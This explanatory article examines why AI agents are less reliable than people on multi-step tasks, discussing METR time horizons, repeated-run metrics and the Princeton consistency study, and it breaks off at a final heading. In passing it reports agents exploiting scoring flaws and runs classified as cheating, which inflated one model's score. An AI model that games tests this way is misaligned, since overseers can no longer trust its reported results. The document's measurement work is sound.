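# What limits the reliability of AI agents on multi-step tasks compared with humans

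## What reliability means and the two explanations for its absence

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps, calling software tools and reading what they return. People use agents to fix code, answer customers, look things up and handle paperwork. Agents finish many tasks that would take a person hours. They also fail on tasks of the same kind, sometimes without any sign of the failure in their final message, so they are hard to leave unsupervised. People make mistakes too, but an employer expects a competent clerk to get a familiar job right nearly every time, to ask when a document is unclear and to check the result before sending it.

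Researchers disagree about what limits the reliability of AI agents. One explanation, which can be called the generation explanation, is that agents produce too many wrong plans and actions. The other, the judgment explanation, is that agents misjudge when to go ahead, when to bring in a person and when to check their own work, so errors get through that somebody could have stopped. The two explanations point to different remedies, but they are hard to tell apart because either can explain the same failed task.

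### How an agent works through a task

A language model only takes in and produces text, so it cannot open a file or move money by itself. The software around it, called the harness (or scaffold by some writers), carries out such actions. The harness gives the model the instruction and a list of tools, runs whichever tool call the model writes, adds the result to the text, and passes all of it back to the model for the next step. It also ends the process, for instance when the model writes a final answer or reaches a limit on steps. A run is one attempt at a task, from the instruction to the final result, and its trajectory is the full record of its actions and observations.

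Suppose a company gives an agent a supplier's invoice and asks it to schedule the payment so that the money arrives on time. The invoice is dated 10 March and says "30 days". Under the contract with this supplier, the 30 days run from the invoice date, so payment is due on 9 April.

1. The agent opens the invoice and notes the amount, the date and the term.
2. It opens the contract and misreads the clause. It counts the 30 days from the end of the month and writes down 30 April as the due date.
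3. It looks up how long the bank needs and books a transfer that will arrive on 30 April.
4. It enters the sum in the cash forecast for the last week of April.
5. It registers the payment on the supplier's website, which returns a confirmation page. Among other details the page shows a due date of 9 April.
6. It reports to the company that the payment is in place and on time.

The money arrives three weeks late and the supplier adds a charge. The agent's only error was a misreading in step 2. It carried out the transfer, the forecast and the registration competently, but for the wrong date.

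To find out whether a run like this succeeded, a tester has to check the outcome, meaning the state the run leaves behind, rather than rely on the agent's last message. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers from the company that makes the Claude models, gives the example of a flight-booking agent. Its last message may be that it has booked the flight, but the run succeeded only if the reservation exists in the database. The failure in the invoice case is harder to detect because the booking does exist, so a tester who looked only for a booking would pass the run.

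The harness could also have caused the misreading. If it had cut the contract short to save space and dropped the end of the clause, the same model might have written the same wrong date. Anthropic therefore treats any test of "an agent" as a test of the model and harness together. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, reports that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness. It lists as unresolved the question of how much of an agent's ability comes from the model and how much from the harness.

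### Ability and reliability

While ability is whether an agent can ever do a task, reliability is whether it does the task every time and whether people can foresee and tolerate any failures.

The gap between the two can be wide. Suppose the agent schedules an invoice of this kind correctly 75% of the time, and its runs are independent. Over three runs, it has a more than 98% chance of getting at least one right, but only about a 42% chance of getting all three right. Anthropic uses the 42% figure to make the same point. The higher number is useful for judging whether agents can handle invoices at all, but the supplier wants each payment on time and so has reason to care about the lower one.

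In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues defined reliability as continuity of correct service, and dependability, a broader term, as the ability to avoid failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. Writers on AI agents distinguish the two less clearly. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of measures, uses "reliability" narrowly, for consistent performance over time and across repetitions, and distinguishes it from robustness, which is success under altered conditions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses it broadly, to cover consistency, robustness, predictability and limits on harm.

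The broad sense is more useful here because consistency alone is a poor guide to whether anyone can depend on an agent. An agent that misreads the payment clause on every invoice in the same way is perfectly consistent, and once somebody notices, one rule can correct every date. An agent that unpredictably misreads one invoice in four is right far more often, but a person has to check every invoice to find the errors. Severity also matters, since a late charge is a nuisance but money transferred to the wrong account may be impossible to recover.

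How reliable an agent needs to be depends on whether a person reviews its work. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, from a Princeton University project that tracks agent tests, make this distinction. Moderate reliability may be enough for a coding assistant, whose output a person reviews anyway. For a system that acts unattended, succeeding nine times in ten is unacceptable if the failures are unpredictable.

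Any count of failures also depends on how the task was specified. According to Avižienis and colleagues, a system can fail either by departing from its specification or because the specification did not properly describe what the system was for. Anthropic reports a case of the second kind, in which Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking test by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result. If the company in the invoice case had never written down when the 30 days begin, it would be hard to call 30 April the agent's error, though it would still be fair to ask why the agent went ahead.

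### What each explanation claims

Generation quality is how often the plans, actions and repairs an agent produces are correct. According to the generation explanation, this rate is too low for long tasks, because one wrong step can spoil everything after it and a long task has many steps that could go wrong. On this view, the invoice was wrong because the agent misread a clause. A model that read contracts better, or a harness that presented the clause more clearly, would have produced 9 April, and the rest of the run would have been fine.

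The judgment explanation focuses on the agent's decisions about when to defer and when to check. Deferring means asking a person, handing the task over or stopping instead of going on alone. Checking means testing work already done to find out whether it is right. On this view, the misreading in step 2 is an ordinary slip that a tired clerk might make, and the failure to catch it is what needs explaining. The invoice gave only "30 days", without a starting point, and the agent did not ask the purchasing department. It booked the transfer without rereading the clause. The supplier's confirmation page then displayed the correct date, but the agent went straight on to its final report.

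Deferring can mean asking for information or handing over the task, which have rather different consequences. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026), a study of language models in medicine, separates asking for more information about a patient from transferring the case to a clinician, because a plain choice between answering and abstaining can hide the difference. The same distinction applies in an office, where an agent that asks about a payment continues with it, better informed, while an agent that hands it over leaves the work to a person.

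The two explanations partly overlap. An agent can notice that 9 April on the confirmation page contradicts 30 April in its notes only if it reads the page correctly, which depends on generation quality. The agent also generates any repair, and the repair can be wrong. Judgment proper covers the decision to look, to stop or to ask. Some failures will be hard to assign to either explanation, even with the full trajectory available.

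### How an error becomes a failure

Avižienis and colleagues distinguish faults, errors and failures, each of which can cause the next. A fault is the underlying cause, such as a weakness in how the model handles payment clauses. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, here the wrong date in the agent's notes. A failure occurs when the service itself goes wrong, here when the money arrives late. They stress that many errors never cause a failure, and the judgment explanation depends on this.

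For a task to fail in the end, then, an error has to arise, the agent has to miss it or fail to repair it, and no handover or question may bring in a person who would have prevented the damage. As a product of chances:

chance of failure = *e* × *u* × *n*

Here *e* is the chance that the agent, working alone, makes an error that would spoil the result. *u* is the chance that the agent fails to notice and repair such an error once it has made one. *n* is the chance that, when an error goes unrepaired, the agent doesn't bring in somebody who could have prevented the failure. The generation explanation is mainly about *e*, but it also covers part of *u* because repairs take skill. The judgment explanation covers *n* and the rest of *u*.

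An example with invented numbers shows why the distinction is hard to test. Suppose an agent handles 100 invoices with *e* at 40%, *u* at 50% and *n* at 100%, which means it never defers. We then halve one factor at a time.

| Version of the agent | Invoices with an error | Repaired by the agent | Passed to a person | Right, without help | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 | 20 | 0 | 80 | 20 |
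| Half as many errors | 20 | 10 | 0 | 90 | 10 |
| Half as many errors missed or left unrepaired | 40 | 30 | 0 | 90 | 10 |
| Half of the unrepaired errors passed on | 40 | 20 | 20 | 70 | 10 |

In the last row, the agent passes on ten invoices with an unrepaired error and, because its judgment is imperfect, ten that had no error.

All three changes cut the wrong results from 20 to 10. The agent that makes fewer errors and the agent that repairs more of them also both end with 90 correct payments, so nobody can tell from the final scores alone which improvement took place. To find out, an investigator has to read the trajectories or change one factor while holding the others fixed.

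The table simplifies how real agents behave. A check can introduce an error if the agent changes a date that was correct. The factors are also related. Whatever made 30 April look right in step 2 may well make it look right again on a second reading, so an agent could be worst at catching the errors it makes most readily. The formula allows for this because *u* is conditional on the error, but we can't assume that a value of *u* measured on easy planted mistakes also holds for the agent's own.

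### What deferring can and cannot improve

In the last row of the table, deferring has halved the wrong results, but the agent now completes 70 invoices alone instead of 80. In general, handing work over removes wrong results without adding to the tasks the agent can do by itself, and every unnecessary handover subtracts one. An agent that passed on all 100 invoices would make no mistakes but save nobody any work. *READY or Not* (2026), on the use of agents in companies, describes the same trade-off between the share of cases a system handles automatically and the error among the cases it accepts.

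A single score can make the change look like progress or decline. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) recommends separating coverage, the share of questions a model answers, from risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. In the invoice example, coverage drops from 100% to 80% and risk falls from 20% to 12.5%. Overall accuracy, which counts every abstention as wrong, falls from 80% to 70%. The number of wrong answers across all 100 cases, a measure that in effect counts abstentions as correct, halves from 20 to 10.

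Asking is a partial exception. If the purchasing department replies that the days are counted from the invoice date, the agent may finish a task it would otherwise have got wrong, but not unaided. Checking is different because a successful repair replaces a wrong result with a right one. So if people complete more tasks unaided than agents do, better deferring cannot close that gap. It could still make an agent safe enough to leave running, which is what many employers actually want.

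### Where researchers stand

Some researchers expect agents to become more reliable as models improve. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) argues that once accuracy per step is high, small further gains greatly lengthen the tasks a model can complete. According to *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), halving the error rate per step roughly doubles that length. However, *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that accuracy per step rose with model size but never reached 100% on any non-trivial task, and that agents rarely recovered after an error.

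A second view is that reliability is a separate property that needs its own work. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan take this view in *New Paper*, but they grant that the distinction would stop mattering if accuracy were high enough. For unattended, high-stakes work, they put that threshold at 99.9% to 99.999%.

Others, including Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), think judgment is the limiting factor. The coding and database tasks in their *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* withhold information that the agent can get only by asking. *AgentAbstain* (2026) provides some support for this view. Across 17 models, agents were right 80.6% of the time when they should act and 59.1% of the time when they should hold back.

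The two camps are partly talking about different tasks. The simple calculation behind the optimistic view assumes that every step has the same independent chance of success, so it leaves out an agent's ability to stop and ask or go back and fix something. A test that hides necessary information is slanted the other way, because even an agent that reads contracts perfectly would fail it without asking someone a question.

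## Comparing agents and people on the same tasks

Before asking why agents fail, it helps to know how much more often they fail than people do. Measuring this requires giving both the same tasks and counting their failures, which is expensive because skilled people charge for their hours. In these comparisons, people also fail many of the tasks.

The best-known comparison comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the agent would complete at a stated rate, such as 50% or 80%.

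### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure.

1. METR collects tasks that a program can score automatically. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They are self-contained, so neither a person nor an agent needs inside knowledge of a project.
2. It pays professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to complete the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded, a kind of average that one very slow person can't dominate.
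3. It gives the agent six independent runs at each task, within limits on time and on the amount of text. Reviewers go through suspicious runs and rescore any in which the agent exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work.
4. It fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task, then reads off the lengths at which the curve passes through 50% and 80%.

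The curve is a logistic function. In the form that METR (2026) uses in a detailed account of its statistics, it comes to this:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, and METR fits *h* and *β* separately for each agent. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%, so *h* is the 50% horizon. *β* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting the chance to 80% and solving for *t* gives an 80% horizon of *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*).

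In August 2025, METR put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). Those figures imply a *β* of about 0.8. Raising the agent's success rate from 50% to 80% therefore requires tasks less than a fifth as long.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that horizon is an average, and the agent's chances vary from task to task. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

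*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* points out that the 80% horizon is ambiguous. It could mean the task length at which an agent has an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty for that length, which is roughly what METR calculates, or on a randomly picked task of that length. The two definitions give different horizons, and an employer who hands an agent whatever comes in next would want the second.

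### What the newest models score

METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026, has a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes but an 80% horizon of only a little over an hour.

The 12-hour figure is very uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours and, despite working at METR, does not take the number literally. When METR left out the tasks whose descriptions are public, the estimate dropped to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because this removed a few optimisation problems on which the model had done extremely well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these problems.

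The choice of curve also affects the estimated horizons. Agents occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy, and the logistic curve can fit those failures only by becoming shallower, which raises its predicted success rate on long tasks. METR tried marking every task under 15 minutes as a success. Although this improved on Opus 4.6's actual results, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled. Other reasonable curves, including one that treats failure as a hazard during the task, lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise 80% horizons by up to 100%.

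In May 2026, when METR published an estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on its current tasks. The suite has too few long tasks to tell the strongest models apart. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 version, would take people eight hours or more.

The definition of success can matter more than any of this. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the 50% horizon was 11.3 hours if attempts that METR classified as cheating counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, according to eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). The lower number is the relevant one for anyone who has to rely on the work, because a result that passes only by cheating is no use to them.

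METR has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The Information reported that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The length of task that the leading models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

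The time a task takes people is an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the results of 26 models on 228 METR tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with human time. The estimated difficulty barely rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one far more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

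### How often people fail

A horizon compares an agent with a fixed success rate rather than with a person, because the method does not guarantee that people succeed at half of the tasks of a given length, let alone 80%. But METR also recorded how often its human testers, whom it calls baseliners, succeeded, so it is possible to fit the same kind of curve to their results.

On the baseliners' curve, the success rate is 80% for tasks of about 8 minutes and 50% for tasks of 98 minutes. By METR's measure, these professionals had shorter horizons than GPT-5. People can fail half of the tasks rated at 98 minutes because a task's length is based only on the times of those who completed it correctly.

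One reanalysis of METR's published fits proposes comparing the two curves directly and looking for the task length at which they cross. These are the success rates the fitted curves give for the baseliners and for GPT-5:

| Task length | Baseliners | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 74% | 86% |
| 1 hour | 57% | 67% |
| 2 hours | 47% | 53% |
| 4.5 hours | 36% | 36% |
| 8 hours | 29% | 26% |
| 16 hours | 22% | 16% |

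GPT-5 was more reliable than the human baseliners on tasks of up to about four and a half hours, roughly twice its own 50% horizon. On longer tasks the baseliners did better, because their success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer. Neither was dependable at four and a half hours, where both failed almost two times in three.

For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the same comparison puts the crossing point at an absurd task length of 444 billion minutes. The model's success rate starts higher than the human baseliners' and falls with task length at almost the same pace, so the two curves practically never cross. Because they are nearly parallel, a slight change in the slope of either curve moves the crossing point enormously.

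Changing only the human figures is enough to make people outperform agents on all but short tasks. METR considers its human baseliners poorly incentivised, so the reanalysis recalculated the crossing point, the task length at which people overtake an agent, on the assumption that well-paid people would complete 50% of 16-hour tasks instead of 22%. Opus 4.5, which otherwise beats people at every length, then beats them only on tasks shorter than 35.9 minutes. The crossing point for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max falls from 440 minutes to 39.4, slightly above that of Opus 4.5. Nobody has measured how well-paid people would do, so the 50% is a guess, though not an outlandish one.

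### Why the human figures are weak

The human curve may understate what people can do, because a contractor paid to attempt a task has less reason to persist when stuck hours into it than an employee who has to live with the result. The understatement is probably worst on the longest tasks, where the comparison matters most.

The baseliners also lacked context. METR advises reading a two-hour task as one that a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. Somebody who already knew the project would probably need less time, and measured against that person's times, the same agent would have a shorter horizon. To keep the comparison fair to agents and people, METR uses only tasks that newcomers can do, but most people are employed because they know things that a newcomer does not.

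The longest tasks often have no measured human time. METR had timed people successfully on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January 2026 suite. For the rest it relied on estimates. A researcher makes these, sometimes with an expert's help, when nobody has attempted or finished the task.

Both the measured and the estimated task lengths are imprecise. METR calculates that 80% of single human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four. A four-hour task could easily be recorded as taking one hour or twelve. The tasks that look longest are more likely to be overestimates, which would inflate the 50% horizons of the strongest agents. METR thinks correcting for this could lower those horizons by around 30%, but it can't rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

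Some of the error instead makes the agents' horizons look too short. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, included failed human attempts instead of discarding them, the agents' horizons rose by 28% to 47%. This makes sense because a task that several professionals fail is harder than the one successful person's time suggests. A systematic error as large as the normal spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

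The doubling time of agents' horizons is far less sensitive to all this, changing by less than 10% in every variation ErnestScribbler tried. It could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to its stronger baseliners, which could not be tested with the available data. METR's measurements are therefore much better evidence that agents are improving fast than that they have passed people at any particular task length.

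### Tests beyond METR's software tasks

On some other multi-step tests, agents have gone from near zero to roughly human level within months. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle and the leading models scored under 1%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% for the model of that name.

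OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and takes roughly 40 minutes per task. This is an improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. But without a score for people on the same tasks, 72.6% could be well above or well below an ordinary office worker's score.

METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when it scored the result as a whole instead of by automatic tests. A colleague may still reject code that passes every test.

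The new METR suite includes tasks of this kind. In one, models design new tests of AI systems. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The gap is closing, though. METR places newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on test design, whereas models from a year earlier were clearly below it.

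Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested six models more directly, on its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its general index of AI capabilities. That standard determines whether somebody can hand the work over, although it is not a measured human success rate and some employees presumably miss it on some days.

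### Results from work inside AI companies

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers a larger body of real work. It estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours.

Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model for its users).

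These results are hard to reconcile with a horizon of a working week. If the leading agents succeed half the time on METR tasks that take a person 40 hours, they should do much better than 46% on tasks that take two to four hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimates that, at 80% success, the horizons that benchmarks imply are 33 times as long as the one Naam derives from OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as the one from Google's.

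That multiple is uncertain because Naam did not have METR measurements for all the models involved and inferred their horizons from Epoch's capability index, which may not convert neatly into hours. Some of the tasks researchers gave the agents may also have been impossible, in which case a person would have failed them too. Even if the estimate is several times too high, a large gap remains between test tasks and real ones. Newsroom America notes that OpenAI reports worse performance on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original suite, and that people disagree about what the difference means.

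OpenAI's figure also lacks a human counterpart, because "two to four hours" describes how long a person would need and doesn't measure how often a person would fail. Staff choose which tasks to hand over, so the sample may lean towards work they think an agent can do or work they would rather avoid. Like any count of tasks completed unaided, the figure also excludes tasks in which the agent stopped to ask a question, even a good one.

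### The level of reliability that employers expect

On short, self-contained software tasks with an automatic scorer, agents do better and work faster than the people METR hired. They do worse than people on tasks where an expert has to judge the result, such as designing tests or doing Epoch's work. For software tasks of a day or more, the ranking depends on human completion times, most of which nobody has measured.

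None of these results reaches the reliability an employer would need to leave an agent unsupervised. METR mentions research suggesting that people fail trivial tasks between once in 200 attempts and once in 100. A fair comparison with a careful clerk would therefore need a 99% horizon. METR (2026) does not publish one because it would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% were faulty, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and the estimated 99% horizon of every model would be zero. METR expects the trend at higher reliability to resemble the trends at 50% and 80% but has not measured it.

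METR's tasks narrow down the causes of failure a little. Because they are self-contained and the agent works alone, it has nobody to ask and would learn little by asking. In the formula for the chance of failure, *n* is therefore 100%, and a run cannot fail because the agent made a poor decision about when to ask. In real work, instructions have gaps that colleagues could fill, which may partly explain why agents do so much worse there. But real tasks are also messier and judged more strictly, and a success rate alone does not show how much each of these differences matters. An agent that always completes half of the tasks and never completes the rest would also have the same success rate as one that completes every task half of the time.

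## Running the same task many times to separate inability from inconsistency

To tell those two agents apart, a tester has to run each task more than once. Two scores summarise the results. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* runs of a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. If the runs are independent and the agent has a chance *p* of completing the task in any one of them:

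pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

pass^k = *p*^*k*

The tester works out both scores for each task and then averages over the tasks. Take two agents that attempt the same ten tasks three times each:

| Agent | Success in a single run | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always completes five tasks, never the other five | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Completes every task half of the time | 50% | 87.5% | 12.5% |

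The first agent is easier to use, because a company can give it the five tasks it can do and leave the rest to people. But if checking the results takes little effort, the company could run the second agent three times on each task, keep any correct result, and get almost 88% of the work done.

### How much perfect selection could add

Selecting among k runs can therefore raise an agent's success rate to pass@k at most, and only if the selector always picks a successful run when one exists.

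METR found that GPT-5 always completed about a third of tasks, never completed another third, and sometimes completed the rest. If it completes the mixed third half of the time, its overall success rate is 33% + 17% = 50%. Selecting a successful run whenever there is one would raise that to about 67%. Of the 50 points of failure, 33 come from tasks it never completed, so about two thirds of its failures look like inability and one third like inconsistency.

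METR gives this split only for GPT-5, but other tests allow the same calculation for later models. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, analysed three runs by each of 22 models on 108 tasks from Toolathlon, a test in which agents work with ordinary software such as email, calendars and databases. These are the results for six of the models, all from 2025:

| Model | Success in a single run | At least one of three runs | All three runs | Gain from perfect selection |
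|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43.5% | 57.4% | 30.6% | 13.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36.4% | 48.1% | 23.1% | 11.7 points |
| DeepSeek 3.2 (thinking) | 35.2% | 54.6% | 16.7% | 19.4 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.3% | 43.5% | 22.2% | 10.2 points |
| Grok 4 Fast | 18.9% | 33.0% | 5.7% | 14.1 points |
| o3 | 18.6% | 26.8% | 10.3% | 8.2 points |

DeepSeek 3.2 and GPT-5.1 have almost the same success rate on single runs, but DeepSeek solved far more tasks at least once and fewer tasks every time. DeepSeek could therefore gain more from a good way of selecting among repeated attempts, while GPT-5.1's results are easier to predict.

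For all six models, most failures were on tasks the model never completed. Across the whole data set, a model succeeded every time on 12.5% of tasks, failed every time on 65.0% and had mixed results on 22.5%. By these figures, about 85% of failed runs were on tasks the same model failed all three times, and picking a successful run whenever there was one would raise the average success rate from 24% to 35%. Inability therefore accounts for much more of the failure in these data than inconsistency does, although Lee's title stresses unreliability.

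The proportions differ from test to test. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), the newer model DeepSeek-V4-Pro attempted 107 tasks in operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling. It solved 47 of them in at least one of three runs but only 14 in all three. Of the 34 hard tasks, it solved 11 at least once and only one in all three runs. Its average score barely changed from run to run, so comparing only the averages would have hidden this inconsistency.

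Three runs are too few to distinguish tasks an agent can never complete from those it rarely completes. An agent with a 20% chance of completing a task will fail three times in a row about half of the time, and one with a 90% chance will succeed three times in a row 73% of the time. With more runs, more tasks show a mix of successes and failures. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) uses data from two open models that each attempted 500 software tasks ten times. One model had mixed outcomes on 41% of the tasks and the other on 35%. Some of the apparent inability in three-run tests is therefore inconsistency that more runs would reveal.

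Tasks that an agent never completes and tasks with mixed results correspond only loosely to the generation and judgment explanations, respectively. An agent that schedules an invoice correctly in two runs out of three can read the contract, but either steadier reading or a second look might fix the third run. An agent that always fails may be able to do every part of the task but skip the same check each time. If it ignores the supplier's confirmation page in every run, even a perfect selector has no correct run to choose, although looking at that page would have fixed them all. The ceiling limits what anyone can gain by choosing among finished runs, but checking during a run could in principle go beyond it.

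### The Princeton reliability study

The broadest study of repeated runs is by Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton, who tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent talks to customers and changes or refunds their bookings. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton team used the remaining 26.

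The protocol calls for five runs of each task under identical conditions. The team set the temperature to zero where a model supported this, to minimize randomness in how the model picks its next word. Outcomes still varied, because small differences in how busy servers carry out the arithmetic can change a word and then everything after it. The team warns that agents in normal use, often at higher temperatures, may be less consistent than its results suggest.

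To measure outcome consistency, the team takes the share of runs that succeeded on each task, *p̂*, and averages this quantity over all tasks:

consistency = (2*p̂* − 1)²

A task scores 1 for consistency if all five runs succeed or all five fail. It scores 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two. An earlier version of the formula mistakenly gave zero to every task without a unanimous result.

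A weak model can score well on consistency because failing the same task every time counts as consistent. On τ-bench, Princeton gives Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, a consistency score of 0.76, although it succeeded in only 20.5% of its runs.

The study concludes that outcome consistency remains low across all models and has improved much less than accuracy. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, covers models as recent as GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, accuracy on τ-bench rose from 60.3% to 79.5%, while outcome consistency rose only from 0.795 to 0.829.

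Although the protocol specifies five runs, the τ-bench figures appear to come from three runs per task, since 79.5% is 62 successes in 78 runs. If so, GPT-5.2 had mixed outcomes on six of the 26 tasks and GPT-5.5 on five. The number of tasks never completed fell from seven or eight with GPT-5.2 to two or three with GPT-5.5. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from tasks that GPT-5.2 never completed, while the number with mixed outcomes barely changed.

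By the same arithmetic, GPT-5.5 would succeed on 88% to 92% of tasks if its best attempt were always selected, about ten points above its actual success rate. Inconsistency causes roughly half of its failures on this test, a larger share than for GPT-5 on METR's tasks or Claude Opus 4.5 on Toolathlon. The test has only 26 tasks, so one or two different outcomes would shift these figures noticeably.

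GAIA is harder to do consistently than τ-bench. Princeton reports that GPT-5.5's overall consistency, a broader score that also covers the steps an agent takes and the resources it uses, is 0.84 on τ-bench and 0.61 on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's airline tasks leave fewer ways to go wrong, whereas an open web search can take many different paths.

Larger models are often no more consistent than smaller ones. In Princeton's comparison of Google's models, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 71.8% of the time on τ-bench and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash 59.0%, but their overall consistency scores were 0.74 and 0.75. The consistency scores of the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash are also within 0.03 of each other on both tests. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard suggests that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a task in more ways. That is plausible, but the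 study did not test it.

### Reworded instructions and technical faults

The Princeton team also had another model, GPT-4o, reword each instruction five ways without changing its meaning. Separately, it made tools time out or return errors with a probability of 20%, and it altered details such as date formats and the names of data fields. Each robustness score is the agent's accuracy under the change divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1.

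Rewording reduced accuracy more than faults did for all 15 agents on Princeton's dashboard. Averaged over the two tests, τ-bench and GAIA, eight agents lost almost no accuracy to faults, while all 15 lost between 4% and 24% of their normal accuracy to rewording. The newest models have largely overcome the problem on τ-bench, where GPT-5.5 lost no accuracy to rewording or faults. The drops are larger on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of the question can lead an agent to run a different search.

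One likely reason for the contrast is that a fault usually produces an error message, which prompts the agent to try again, whereas a misunderstood phrase produces none. Some of GPT-4o's rewordings may also have changed the meaning slightly, in which case a careful clerk might have made mistakes too.

The rewording result is hard to assign to just one of the two explanations. Both wordings contain all the information the agent needs, so a failure on the second is primarily a failure to understand it. But if the test had allowed questions, an agent that noticed it was unsure how to read the request could have asked.

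### Whether consistency follows from ability

Rabanser and colleagues argue that equally accurate agents can differ in how predictable their failures are. A good enough model would succeed every time and leave no inconsistency to study, but they say current agents are far from that point.

Under the consistency formula, agents with the same accuracy can have very different consistency scores. An agent that succeeds in 80% of runs could score as little as 0.36, if every task has the same 80% chance of success, or as much as 1, if it always completes the same four fifths of the tasks and always fails the rest. At 99% accuracy, the lowest possible score is 0.96. Very high accuracy therefore guarantees high consistency, but the accuracy agents reach on these tests leaves consistency largely undetermined.

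Lee's data support the objection more than the Princeton scores do. Among the Toolathlon tasks that a model completed at least once, Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model in the table, still had mixed results on 47%, compared with 86% for OpenAI's o4-mini and 100% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The better models were clearly more dependable on tasks they could do. The two studies can both be right because Lee's measure leaves out tasks that a model never completes, whereas under the Princeton formula, failing those tasks every time raises a weak model's score. Lee's measure would matter more to an employer who already knows which tasks to avoid.

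### Comparing good and bad runs of the same task

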